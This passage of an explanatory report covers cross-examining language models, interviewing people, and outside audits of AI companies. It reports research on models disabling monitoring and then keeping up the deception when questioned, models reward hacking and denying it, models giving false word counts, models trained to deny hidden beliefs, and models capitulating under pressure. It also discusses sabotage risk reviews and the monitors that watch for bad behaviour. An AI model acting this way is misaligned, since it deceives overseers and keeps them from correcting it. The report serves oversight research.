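The rest of the interview didn't help either, so this result doesn't show that adapting is useless. Across all 46 people, GPT-5's accuracy was 0.400 with the full transcript and 0.392 with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.407. Ten long answers barely improved accuracy, so a few more were unlikely to help. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because participants answered the fixed follow-ups after the dilemmas, and those exchanges were shorter.

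Su and colleagues then had another model examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, that model found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had mostly described their values and fears in general terms, which left unclear what they would do when two values conflicted.

The adaptive follow-ups helped GPT-5 guess people's self-reported Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 personality categories. With two guesses per person, it was right for 33% of people using the main answers alone and 54% when it also had the adaptive follow-ups. This comparison left out the fixed follow-ups, so any extra questions might have helped as much. On another standard personality test, the adaptive follow-ups made almost no difference.

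A follow-up can draw out an interesting answer that is irrelevant to what the questioner needs to know. Su and colleagues suggest asking how people acted in past situations that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted. Their fixed follow-ups did this to some extent, for example by asking about a forced compromise, but probably still didn't resemble the dilemmas closely enough.

### What makes a follow-up diagnostic

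A question is diagnostic if truthful and untruthful subjects tend to answer it differently. Bayes' rule shows how much an answer should change the questioner's mind:

odds of lying after the answer = odds before × *P*(answer | liar) / *P*(answer | truth-teller)

The two probabilities are the chances that a liar and a truth-teller would give that answer. If they are equal, the questioner learns nothing from the answer, however dramatic it is, which is the problem with pressing children until they change their story.

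Among the police trainees, a verdict of "liar" had a ratio of about 0.86 / 0.15, or 5.7, when it came from a trained interviewer, and about 1.3 when it came from an untrained one. If a suspect had a 10% chance of lying before the interview, the trained interviewer's verdict would raise that chance to 39%, while the untrained interviewer's would raise it only to 12%. Even the trained interviewer would then be wrong about most of the people they accused.

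Before asking a question, the questioner can write down how an honest subject and a dishonest one would probably answer. If the answers are the same, the question won't help tell the two apart. A better question gives honest subjects an opportunity that liars would rather avoid. For example, *Verbal Lie Detection* describes playing interviewees an example of a very detailed account before asking for their own. Truthful people should then add more than liars, who usually try to keep their stories simple.

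It also helps to have independent evidence that the subject doesn't know about. "I didn't use my car that day" is an unremarkable answer until the questioner compares it with a reliable sighting of the car. Such evidence is a better guide than how confident or detailed the subject sounds, but it has to be accurate, because a mistaken sighting would make an honest answer look like a lie.

### Company staff and language models

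Strategic use of evidence should transfer fairly well to interviews with AI company staff, because companies keep dated records of tests and decisions. Suppose a company says it tested a released model for dangerous abilities, but a reviewer has a log showing the test used an earlier version. The reviewer could first ask who ran the test, when, and on which version, and then produce the log. An employee who remembers the test and wants to be open will mention the earlier version.

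A wrong answer would still not prove deception. The students in the mock thefts knew what they had done, but an employee may have confused two versions or never known which one a colleague tested. The reviewer therefore needs to ask how the employee knows and check with whoever ran the test.

Reviewers shouldn't rely on their impression of whether somebody is honest. *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* cites a study of audit interviews in which neither experienced nor inexperienced auditors detected deception better than chance. Unanticipated questions may work less well in a review than in the laboratory, because staff can prepare together or pass the questions on. This is one reason to interview them separately.

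The experiments on children are a poor guide to how easily employees would give in to pressure, because adults who know their subject and have documents in front of them should be harder to sway. A concession made under pressure still needs checking. Clear written questions with time to reply would avoid much of the confusion that courtroom questions cause.

The logic of these methods applies to language models better than the psychology does. Methods designed for people rely on a liar remembering the real event, fearing contradiction and finding it tiring to invent things. A model can produce a long, detailed fiction as easily as a true account, so asking it to say more is less likely to distinguish the two. Its answers also vary between conversations for reasons unrelated to concealment, so an inconsistency is weaker evidence than it would be for a suspect. Like witnesses, models sometimes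 abandon right answers under pressure, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

Comparing an account with a record works for both people and AI systems. If a coding agent says that it tested its program, the questioner can ask which tests it ran and what the results were, then check the reply against its command log. A mismatch shows that the account is false, but not whether the model was concealing something or had made a mistake.

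Unlike interviewers of people, those who question models can measure how diagnostic a question is before they use it. They can ask models with a planted hidden behaviour, and similar models without it, the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations and compare the answers. The indirect methods that Kane and colleagues tried, such as prefilling, failed a test of this kind. A question that passes may still fail on behaviours that nobody planted, so the test result is only a rough guide to how much an ordinary model's answer should count.

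## Cross-examining a model about a particular answer

A questioner can test whether a particular answer is true by asking the model more questions about it and looking for contradictions. The premise is that a false claim tends to contradict the model's other answers. A model that calls Hera the Greek god of marriage, for example, may name Hymenaeus when asked directly who the god of marriage was.

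A contradiction shows that at least one of the statements is false, but not which one. The method also fails when a model's mistakes are consistent with each other.

### One model questioning another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a procedure for two language models, an examinee that makes a claim and an examiner that tests it. The same model can play both parts with different instructions.

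1. The examinee answers a factual question in the form of a claim.
2. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it.
3. The examinee answers them one at a time.
4. The examiner reads the answers and asks follow-up questions if it has any. This step can repeat, up to a limit of five turns.
5. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

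Cohen and colleagues tested three models of the time on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. Examinations averaged six or seven questions. They measured precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The table shows the results when GPT-3 examined its own claims three times and rejected those that failed at least twice. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

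| Question set | Claims that were false | Precision | Recall | True claims rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LAMA | 20% | 81% | 78% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 26% | 83% | 72% | 5% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 79% | 77% | 20% |
| PopQA | 56% | 82% | 71% | 20% |

Cross-examination worked much better than asking GPT-3 whether it was sure, which caught only 18% to 23% of its false claims. ChatGPT did slightly better than GPT-3 at cross-examining itself, with a precision of 82% to 87% and a recall of 76% to 84%.

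The follow-up questions contributed little to these results. Without them, GPT-3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.2 to 3.9 points lower than in a single full examination. On Natural Questions, it scored 68.3 without follow-ups, 68.5 with one full examination, and 78.0 with the majority result of three. Cohen and colleagues emphasize larger drops, such as the one from 78.0 to 68.3, but most of the gain came from repeating the examination. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for choosing questions based on earlier answers.

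Cross-examination can fail when the model answers follow-up questions incorrectly. In one transcript, GPT-3 correctly stated that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. Under questioning, it answered that he had joined Sporting CP that year, and it cited official documents when asked for proof. The examiner accepted the later answers and rejected the true claim.

In another, ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). It repeated the mistake under questioning, and the examiner accepted the claim. ChatGPT also said that the octahedron has eight faces and 12 edges, which contradicts the claim of eight vertices. But to notice the contradiction, the examiner had to know that the vertices minus the edges plus the faces of a convex solid must equal 2, whereas ChatGPT's numbers give 4.

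Cohen and colleagues also told the models to give wrong answers. The three-examination version rejected 76% to 99% of these claims from GPT-3 and 87% to 99% from ChatGPT. The models probably knew many of the right answers, but nobody had told them to defend the wrong ones when questioned. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether cross-examination would catch a model that is trying to deceive. The test also included only false claims, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

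### Questions drawn from the model's explanation

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) derives questions from the model's explanation of its answer and predicts how the model should respond if it is consistent. An examiner that instead invents its own questions may ask some whose answers could not reveal a contradiction.

Their program breaks the question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object. It looks for statements that share a term or mention one of the possible answers, and a language model turns these into yes-or-no questions. The program then compares the replies with its predictions.

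In one example, the model was asked who is giving at a charity dinner where one person donates items for auction and another hands out flyers. It chose the person with the flyers, on the grounds that they were giving information. To be consistent with that choice, it should answer no to "Is donating items giving?" But its explanation also described the donor as "giving items", which suggests yes, so either reply would conflict with part of its original answer.

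Villa and colleagues tested the program on 20 explanations from one model. Three people rated each follow-up question, giving full marks only if it was a clear yes-or-no question that could reveal a contradiction and came with the right predicted answer. The best version earned full marks from at least two raters in 18 of 40 attempts (45%) and failed to produce a usable question and prediction in another 30%. The best version that relied on a language model alone earned full marks in 23 of 60 attempts (38%). With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance.

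The study rated the questions but did not measure how many false answers they exposed. Also, a contradiction in an explanation may mean only that the model explained a correct answer badly.

### Errors that the model repeats

The main limit of cross-examination is that a model can be consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further answers to the same question, generated with some randomness, all meant the same thing.

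Researchers looked for self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats across attempts, in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between attempts, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

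All four types of detection method tested did worse on self-consistent errors than on errors that varied between answers. One method asks the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning. With Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked a varying error as more suspicious than a right answer 88% of the time, but a self-consistent error only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Asking the model whether its own answer was true was also less reliable for self-consistent errors, at 63% compared with 76% for varying ones.

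Tan and colleagues did not test cross-examination, which might do better because it asks about related facts as well as repeating the question. But the octahedron example shows that a model can repeat an error when asked about it in a different way. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand and found that the examinee had given wrong supporting answers in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim.

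The questioner then needs evidence from outside the model. A different model is one possible source, because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Combining internal signals from both models improved detection, though self-consistent errors remained harder to catch than inconsistent ones.

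Documents are better evidence if they address the question. After four models had repeated a wrong answer, Tran gave them a sentence retrieved from reference documents. The models corrected 90 of 111 errors when the top-ranked sentence contained the right answer, and 20 of 330 when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also led one model to abandon up to 70% of its right answers. Comparing the answer with the document is therefore safer than showing the model the document and seeing whether it changes its answer.

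### Asking a model what it did

Cross-examination can also test a model's account of its own actions. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Its researchers gave models a goal and a chance to pursue it covertly, for instance by disabling a monitoring system, and later asked them what they had done. When OpenAI's o1 had acted deceptively, it maintained the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions, often through several rounds of questioning.

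Newer models vary in how honestly they report their actions, and much depends on their training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on test tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the scoring program, but disavowed cheating strategies when asked. Asking a model what it would do in general is therefore a poor substitute for asking what it did in a particular case.

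Training can make a model more forthcoming. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report on its last answer when asked. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. During training, OpenAI rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission could not lower the reward for the answer. In one case, the model labelled its sentences with false word counts to appear to meet a length requirement, then admitted in the report that it had not met the requirement.

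In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a third of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit about 13% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes nearly all of these failures to confusion, caused for example by ambiguous instructions, and calls the work a proof of concept. An outside questioner cannot assume that another model has had this training.

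Training can also teach a model to deny what it does. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief while denying it when asked. One would deny knowing the user's gender, then use feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French. A request that depends on the belief can therefore reveal more than a direct question. When the researchers gave two pairs of these models such tasks, the trained belief appeared in the reply or the written reasoning 60% of the time for one pair and 78% for the other.

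Cooney and colleagues also tried to detect the lies by asking "did you lie?" and examining the model's internal activity as it answered. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method scored 0.81 when the researchers had instructed a model to lie, but 0.65 when they had trained it to. A classifier based on a model's answers to 50 unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A judge model that read the model's written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

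A confession can also be false. Cooney and colleagues discarded any training examples for their detector in which a model answered honestly and then said it had lied. Questioners should not rely on a denial or a confession alone.

### Right answers abandoned under challenge

Like the human witnesses who changed accurate answers, models often give up right answers when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested this on four models from 2025 with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each first answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!" The table gives the share of right answers that became wrong and the share of wrong answers that became right.

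| Model | First answers right | Right answers lost: "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost: "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected: "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected: "You are wrong!" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 1% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7% | 71% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 54% | 23% | 9% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 8% | 19% | 9% | 14% |

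No single wording was safest for every model. Claude held firm when asked if it was sure but gave way when told it was wrong, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found a similar difference between a Qwen model, which gave way more often to simple doubt than to emotional appeals, and a Llama model, which did the opposite. Under pressure, both models abandoned more than 40% of their right answers and corrected no more than 14% of their wrong ones. According to the study, these two rates are not directly comparable, because a right answer can change to any of several wrong ones, but a wrong answer can be corrected in only one way.

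An argument can have the same effect without anyone expressing disagreement. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates might be lower in ordinary use.

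Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate for all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Confronting a model with its own earlier words is a standard way to expose a contradiction in cross-examination, but a model that then backs down may be yielding to the quotation even though its original answer was right.

Nikeghbal and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi in which models often gave in to a counterargument during a conversation, even when they could pick the right answer when shown both positions side by side. A questioner with two conflicting answers might therefore do better to present both in a new conversation, without saying where either came from.

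Neutral wording greatly reduces these false alarms, but it catches few errors. Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of Tran's 200 questions correctly. It abandoned 71 of those right answers after being told "I think that's wrong", but only five when asked to answer again and not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. After that neutral request, it corrected none of its 81 wrong answers and repeated 67 of them unchanged. When simply asked to answer again, it abandoned 12 right answers and corrected four wrong ones. Asking again in neutral terms is therefore fairly harmless, but a stable answer is weak evidence that the model is right.

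### How much a tripped answer proves

Suppose cross-examination flags an answer if the model contradicts itself or changes its answer. It flags 60% of false answers and 15% of true ones, and 5% of all answers are false. Out of 2,000 answers, 100 are false, and cross-examination flags 60 of them. It also flags 285 of the 1,900 true answers. Only 60 of the 345 flagged answers, or about 17%, are false.

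These rates are invented, but the results for GPT-3 on Natural Questions give nearly the same result. The examiner rejected 77% of false claims and 20% of true ones. Half the claims were false, so its precision was 79%. If only 5% had been false, the same rejection rates would have given a precision of about 17%. Precision measured on a test with many false claims therefore doesn't apply to a model that is usually right.

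The questioning is still useful for deciding what to check. In the example, checking the 345 answers that failed would find 60% of the false ones while covering only 17% of the total. Discarding or replacing those answers without checking them would be a mistake, since about five out of six are true. The 1,655 answers that passed still include 40 false ones, so passing lowers the chance that an answer is false from 5% to about 2.4%.

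An answer flagged in both rounds of questioning would have a 46% chance of being false if the second round's mistakes were independent of the first's. The mistakes probably aren't independent, so a different kind of check is usually more useful than another round of the same questions.

### Putting this into practice

The questioner should first write down the claim, related questions, and the replies that would contradict it. The questions should not express doubt or suggest an alternative answer. For example, "Which club did Ronaldo play for in 2004?" tests the claim about Manchester United without suggesting it is wrong.

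Each question should go into a fresh conversation that does not mention the claim. *LM vs LM* told the examinee that the questions concerned its own claim, which may have made it more likely to defend that claim. Separate conversations remove that influence and prevent one wrong reply from affecting the next. Asking each question several times also shows how much the replies vary by chance. These steps will not expose an error that the model makes every time.

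Questions about the model's own actions are an exception. The questioner has to ask them in the original conversation or supply a record of it, because otherwise the model can only guess. Each question can start from the same point, the end of the task, as with Petri's rollbacks.

The questioner should also ask the same kinds of follow-up about answers known to be true, on similar subjects and of similar difficulty, to measure the false-alarm rate for the model and wording in use. If the follow-ups trip 15 of 100 true answers, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 9% to 23%. With the other figures from the example, the chance that a tripped answer is false would then be between 12% and 25%. Measuring the detection rate requires known false answers. These should be mistakes the model made naturally, because those it makes on instruction may be easier to expose.

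Finally, the questioner should check the answer against evidence independent of the model's own account. This might be a reference work for a factual claim, a rerun of the calculation in a program for a numerical answer, or the command log for a coding agent's description of its work. When such evidence is easy to check, it makes sense to start there and cross-examine the model only about what remains unresolved.

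## Questioning an AI company by agreement

Only an AI company knows how it trained a model, what its staff noticed in early versions and how well its internal monitoring works. Outside reviewers can't learn these things by questioning the model, so they have to ask the company. If the company takes part by agreement, it can negotiate what the reviewers see and publish, and it can refuse to answer.

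A well-documented example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and asked METR, a nonprofit, to comment on it publicly. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a security hole in the company's code or poisoning the training data of future models.

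### How the review worked

The review took about ten weeks and had four main steps:

1. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its report, including the passages it planned to remove from the public version. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also received a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and permission to ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.
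2. METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that a reviewer asks a company to confirm or deny in writing. Anthropic had to explain each answer briefly.
3. After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five points.
4. METR also sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers.

The checklist contained ten main assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that the model, including its earlier versions, had never deliberately underperformed in tests. A third was that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. This third assumption makes it harder for a company to keep quiet about a problem and later say that nobody asked. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when evaluating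 GPT-5, so the method starts with roughly the same questions for different companies and then adapts.

The five follow-ups asked:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, the programs that watch for bad behaviour;
- what it knew about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model;
- how it had calculated the increase in computing power between models;
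- how far training might have made the model's written reasoning less reliable as a warning of bad behaviour;
- whether any employee had raised a formal complaint about the risk report or the documents it relied on.

### The answer that changed

The question about written reasoning produced the most important correction. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the idea that a model planning something harmful would probably reveal it in its reasoning. But if training penalises a model for mentioning cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

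In its checklist answers, Anthropic indicated that it had put only negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in the documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The original answer seems to have resulted from poor communication within the company.

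The correction supported one of METR's main criticisms, that Opus 4 could have harmful goals without writing about them. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

Follow-up questions clearly succeeded here, but this is only one case. The checklist already included a question about whether training had penalised the model for reasoning about misbehaviour. The answer improved because a request for detail led somebody to look into it. A fixed questionnaire that required evidence for all ten assumptions might have exposed the same mistake, but with much more work for both sides. METR read the draft and the first answers before choosing its five points, so it could concentrate on those that mattered most to Anthropic's argument.

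### What METR could not check

The other follow-ups were less conclusive. Anthropic supplied evidence about its monitors and the deceptive persona. METR considered testing the monitors on its own examples of bad model behaviour, but decided they were too unlike what the monitors were meant to detect. On the last point, Anthropic said it had received no internal reports that it had broken its safety policy in connection with sabotage, but this could not cover concerns that employees had kept to themselves.

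METR also had to rely on Anthropic's estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra computing power. The estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic explained more of its method when asked, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

The interviews were meant to provide a more independent check. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and allowed METR to contact these volunteers and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the checklist answers.

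One interview that is consistent with the checklist is weak evidence. Suppose a quarter of the employees with relevant knowledge were aware of something that contradicted the checklist. Interviewing one of them at random would miss it 75% of the time, even if everyone spoke freely. Interviewing eight would miss it 10% of the time. Volunteers may also differ from the colleagues who didn't come forward.

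METR had asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers too, so that they could spot mistakes. This check is useful but conflicts with the interviews, because people who have read the official answer can no longer give an independent account. A reviewer who wants both should hold the interviews before circulating the answers.

The public has even less information. METR published the checklist of ten assumptions without Anthropic's answers, so readers can't tell which ones Anthropic confirmed. Because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked METR's review for confidential information before publication, but made no changes.

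An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The drop shows that Anthropic revised its report, but it does not by itself show that the risk went down, because a company can resolve an issue by explaining an argument better without changing the model. Some issues in the published version were new, so the totals do not show how many of the original issues Anthropic resolved.

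### More questions in 2026

METR asked more follow-up questions for its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the newer model Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers requested clarification or further information on more than two dozen points, and some requests led to several rounds of messages. But the account of the process mentions neither an assurance checklist nor staff interviews, so the review seems to have depended more on the company's official answers.

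Some of those answers reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR initially saw a significant gap in the information about the scan. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

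Opus 4.6 had scored well on a test of carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments. That seems the right response, because a mistake in one experiment is also evidence about how carefully the company checks its work.

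METR sometimes dropped a criticism because of an answer that the public cannot examine. For example, it had suggested analysing whether agents given a set of impossible tasks mention their cheating in their written reasoning. Anthropic replied that they generally do, and METR withdrew the point. METR labels such issues as resolved by private correspondence, so readers know that an exchange took place but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

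Private questioning can also make a company's work look better than it was, because the company may fix the weak points before anyone else sees them. METR dealt with this by reviewing two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones from the later review, plus one that private correspondence had already resolved. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the earlier review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

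Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. It did not, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto easier to notice. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a whole review.

### A staff survey with one-sided follow-up

The Opus 4.6 reviews also reveal a problem with how Anthropic questioned its own employees. The company asked 16 of them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and afterwards reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

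In March, METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured five survey respondents to change their answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) returned to the survey. This time, Anthropic revealed that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR (2026) points out that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one.

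METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations but found no reason to think they had involved strong pressure, so it treated the possible bias as a minor issue. However, the choice of whom to contact could cause bias even without pressure, because Anthropic sought clarification only from people whose answers implied a higher risk. If one of the other 11 had misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. Asking all 16 the same neutral follow-up question would have avoided this with little extra work.

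The survey had other weaknesses. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 15 people could all choose it while putting the chance at 40%. One heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have encouraged reassuring answers. METR recommends using more neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting respondents give their own percentage.

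METR concluded that the evidence in this part of Anthropic's report was inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating research in any dangerous field. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information. Not asking was reasonable in this case, since further answers were unlikely to change the verdict on Opus 4.6. But a company with a more capable model could not rely on the same outside evidence, so the weaknesses of the survey would matter much more.

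### Reviewing four companies at once

A review of one model can miss risks from how a company uses its AI systems internally. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) therefore set out a plan to assess whole companies regularly, partly using information requested from them. The first assessment was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

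Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR also gathered non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information could be disclosed, METR wrote a single public report.

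Unlike Anthropic in the earlier reviews, the four companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But they could still limit what the public learned in two other ways.

A company could leave without any public announcement until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth withdrew. If companies are more likely to leave when the findings look bad, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is. Announcing the participants at the start would solve this, although some companies might then refuse to join.

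Second, the companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It says several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without specific notice to readers. A count of the redactions for each company would have revealed more about the process without disclosing the details.

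METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Donations fund METR, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it reviews, but it does need them to give it access to their models. They have also let it use those models for free in its research.

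### Asking every company the same questions

A fixed survey makes answers easier to compare but doesn't allow follow-up questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, uses one for its regular ratings of AI companies. For the summer 2026 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators based on public information and the survey.

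The survey has 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing policies, 6 on outside testing before a model's release, 3 on the internal use of AI, and 9 on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most of these subjects suit a fixed form. For example, a company can say whether its whistleblowing policy covers contractors, and a reader can often check the answer against the policy. The amount of training pressure on a model's reasoning is harder to capture in a fixed form. If Anthropic had answered "negligible" in a survey like this, nobody might have asked a follow-up question.

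Five companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. They also received the five highest grades, averaging 1.83 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, while the four that did not reply averaged 0.58. This gap does not show that the other four were hiding something, because the index counts survey participation as one of its 37 indicators, replies can fill gaps in the public evidence, and more safety-conscious companies may be more willing to answer. Replying did not guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which did not reply, scored 0.87.

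A survey shows where companies differ and which ones won't answer, and a reviewer can then use follow-up questions to investigate the most important answers. The Future of Life Institute also documents all its evidence in appendices, which makes its work easier to check than a review based on confidential answers.

### How much access a reviewer should have

There is no settled standard for how deeply an outside reviewer should be able to question a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. For each level, the table summarises the role of interviews, what an audit could still miss, and the paper's very uncertain estimate of the cost.

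| Level | Staff interviews | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | All relevant staff | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
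| 4 | Interviews at short notice, with multiple independent audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level reached in current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. METR's 2025 review fits level 1 best because it relied heavily on Anthropic's own statements, although METR's access to unredacted documents went somewhat beyond that level.

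At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they interview people in several departments to find out whether decisions follow the written policy, and they repeat some of the company's tests. They can then follow up an answer from one interview by requesting a document or questioning another department.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should get prompt answers to follow-up questions and be free to change the scope of an audit as they learn more. Otherwise, a company could answer a narrow set of questions while serious risks went unexamined. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This would discourage evasion, but only if the agreement lets the auditors publish their conclusion.

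They also recommend that auditors record their questions and standards of success before seeing the results, which reduces the temptation to adjust the standards afterwards. An auditor can still question adaptively by registering a fixed core of questions and keeping a dated log of every question added later, with the reason for it. Readers could then see whether a favourable conclusion came from the original plan or from later changes.

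The proposal's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already do this kind of work and might benefit from more demand for it. AI companies have the opposite incentive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, gives their perspective in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says that reviewers should have appropriate access but receive only the information they need, to protect assets such as training data.

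Both documents describe follow-up as valuable. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of a company's overall safety argument work best with enough time and repeated feedback between the reviewer and the developer. It also warns that documentation describes how a system is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. Staff interviews are an obvious way to look for such differences, but the Forum doesn't mention them.

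The minimum-information rule is also hard to apply when each question depends on earlier answers, because nobody can say at the start exactly which information will be necessary. After Anthropic's first checklist answer, the details of how it had trained the model's reasoning might have seemed unnecessary, yet they exposed the error. A better rule might be to start with limited access and set out in advance how a reviewer can ask for more, who decides, and how quickly. An independent mediator could settle disputes about whether a request is justified.

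### Whether staff can speak freely

Giving outside reviewers access to a company's employees may reveal little if those employees are afraid to answer questions. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why this matters.

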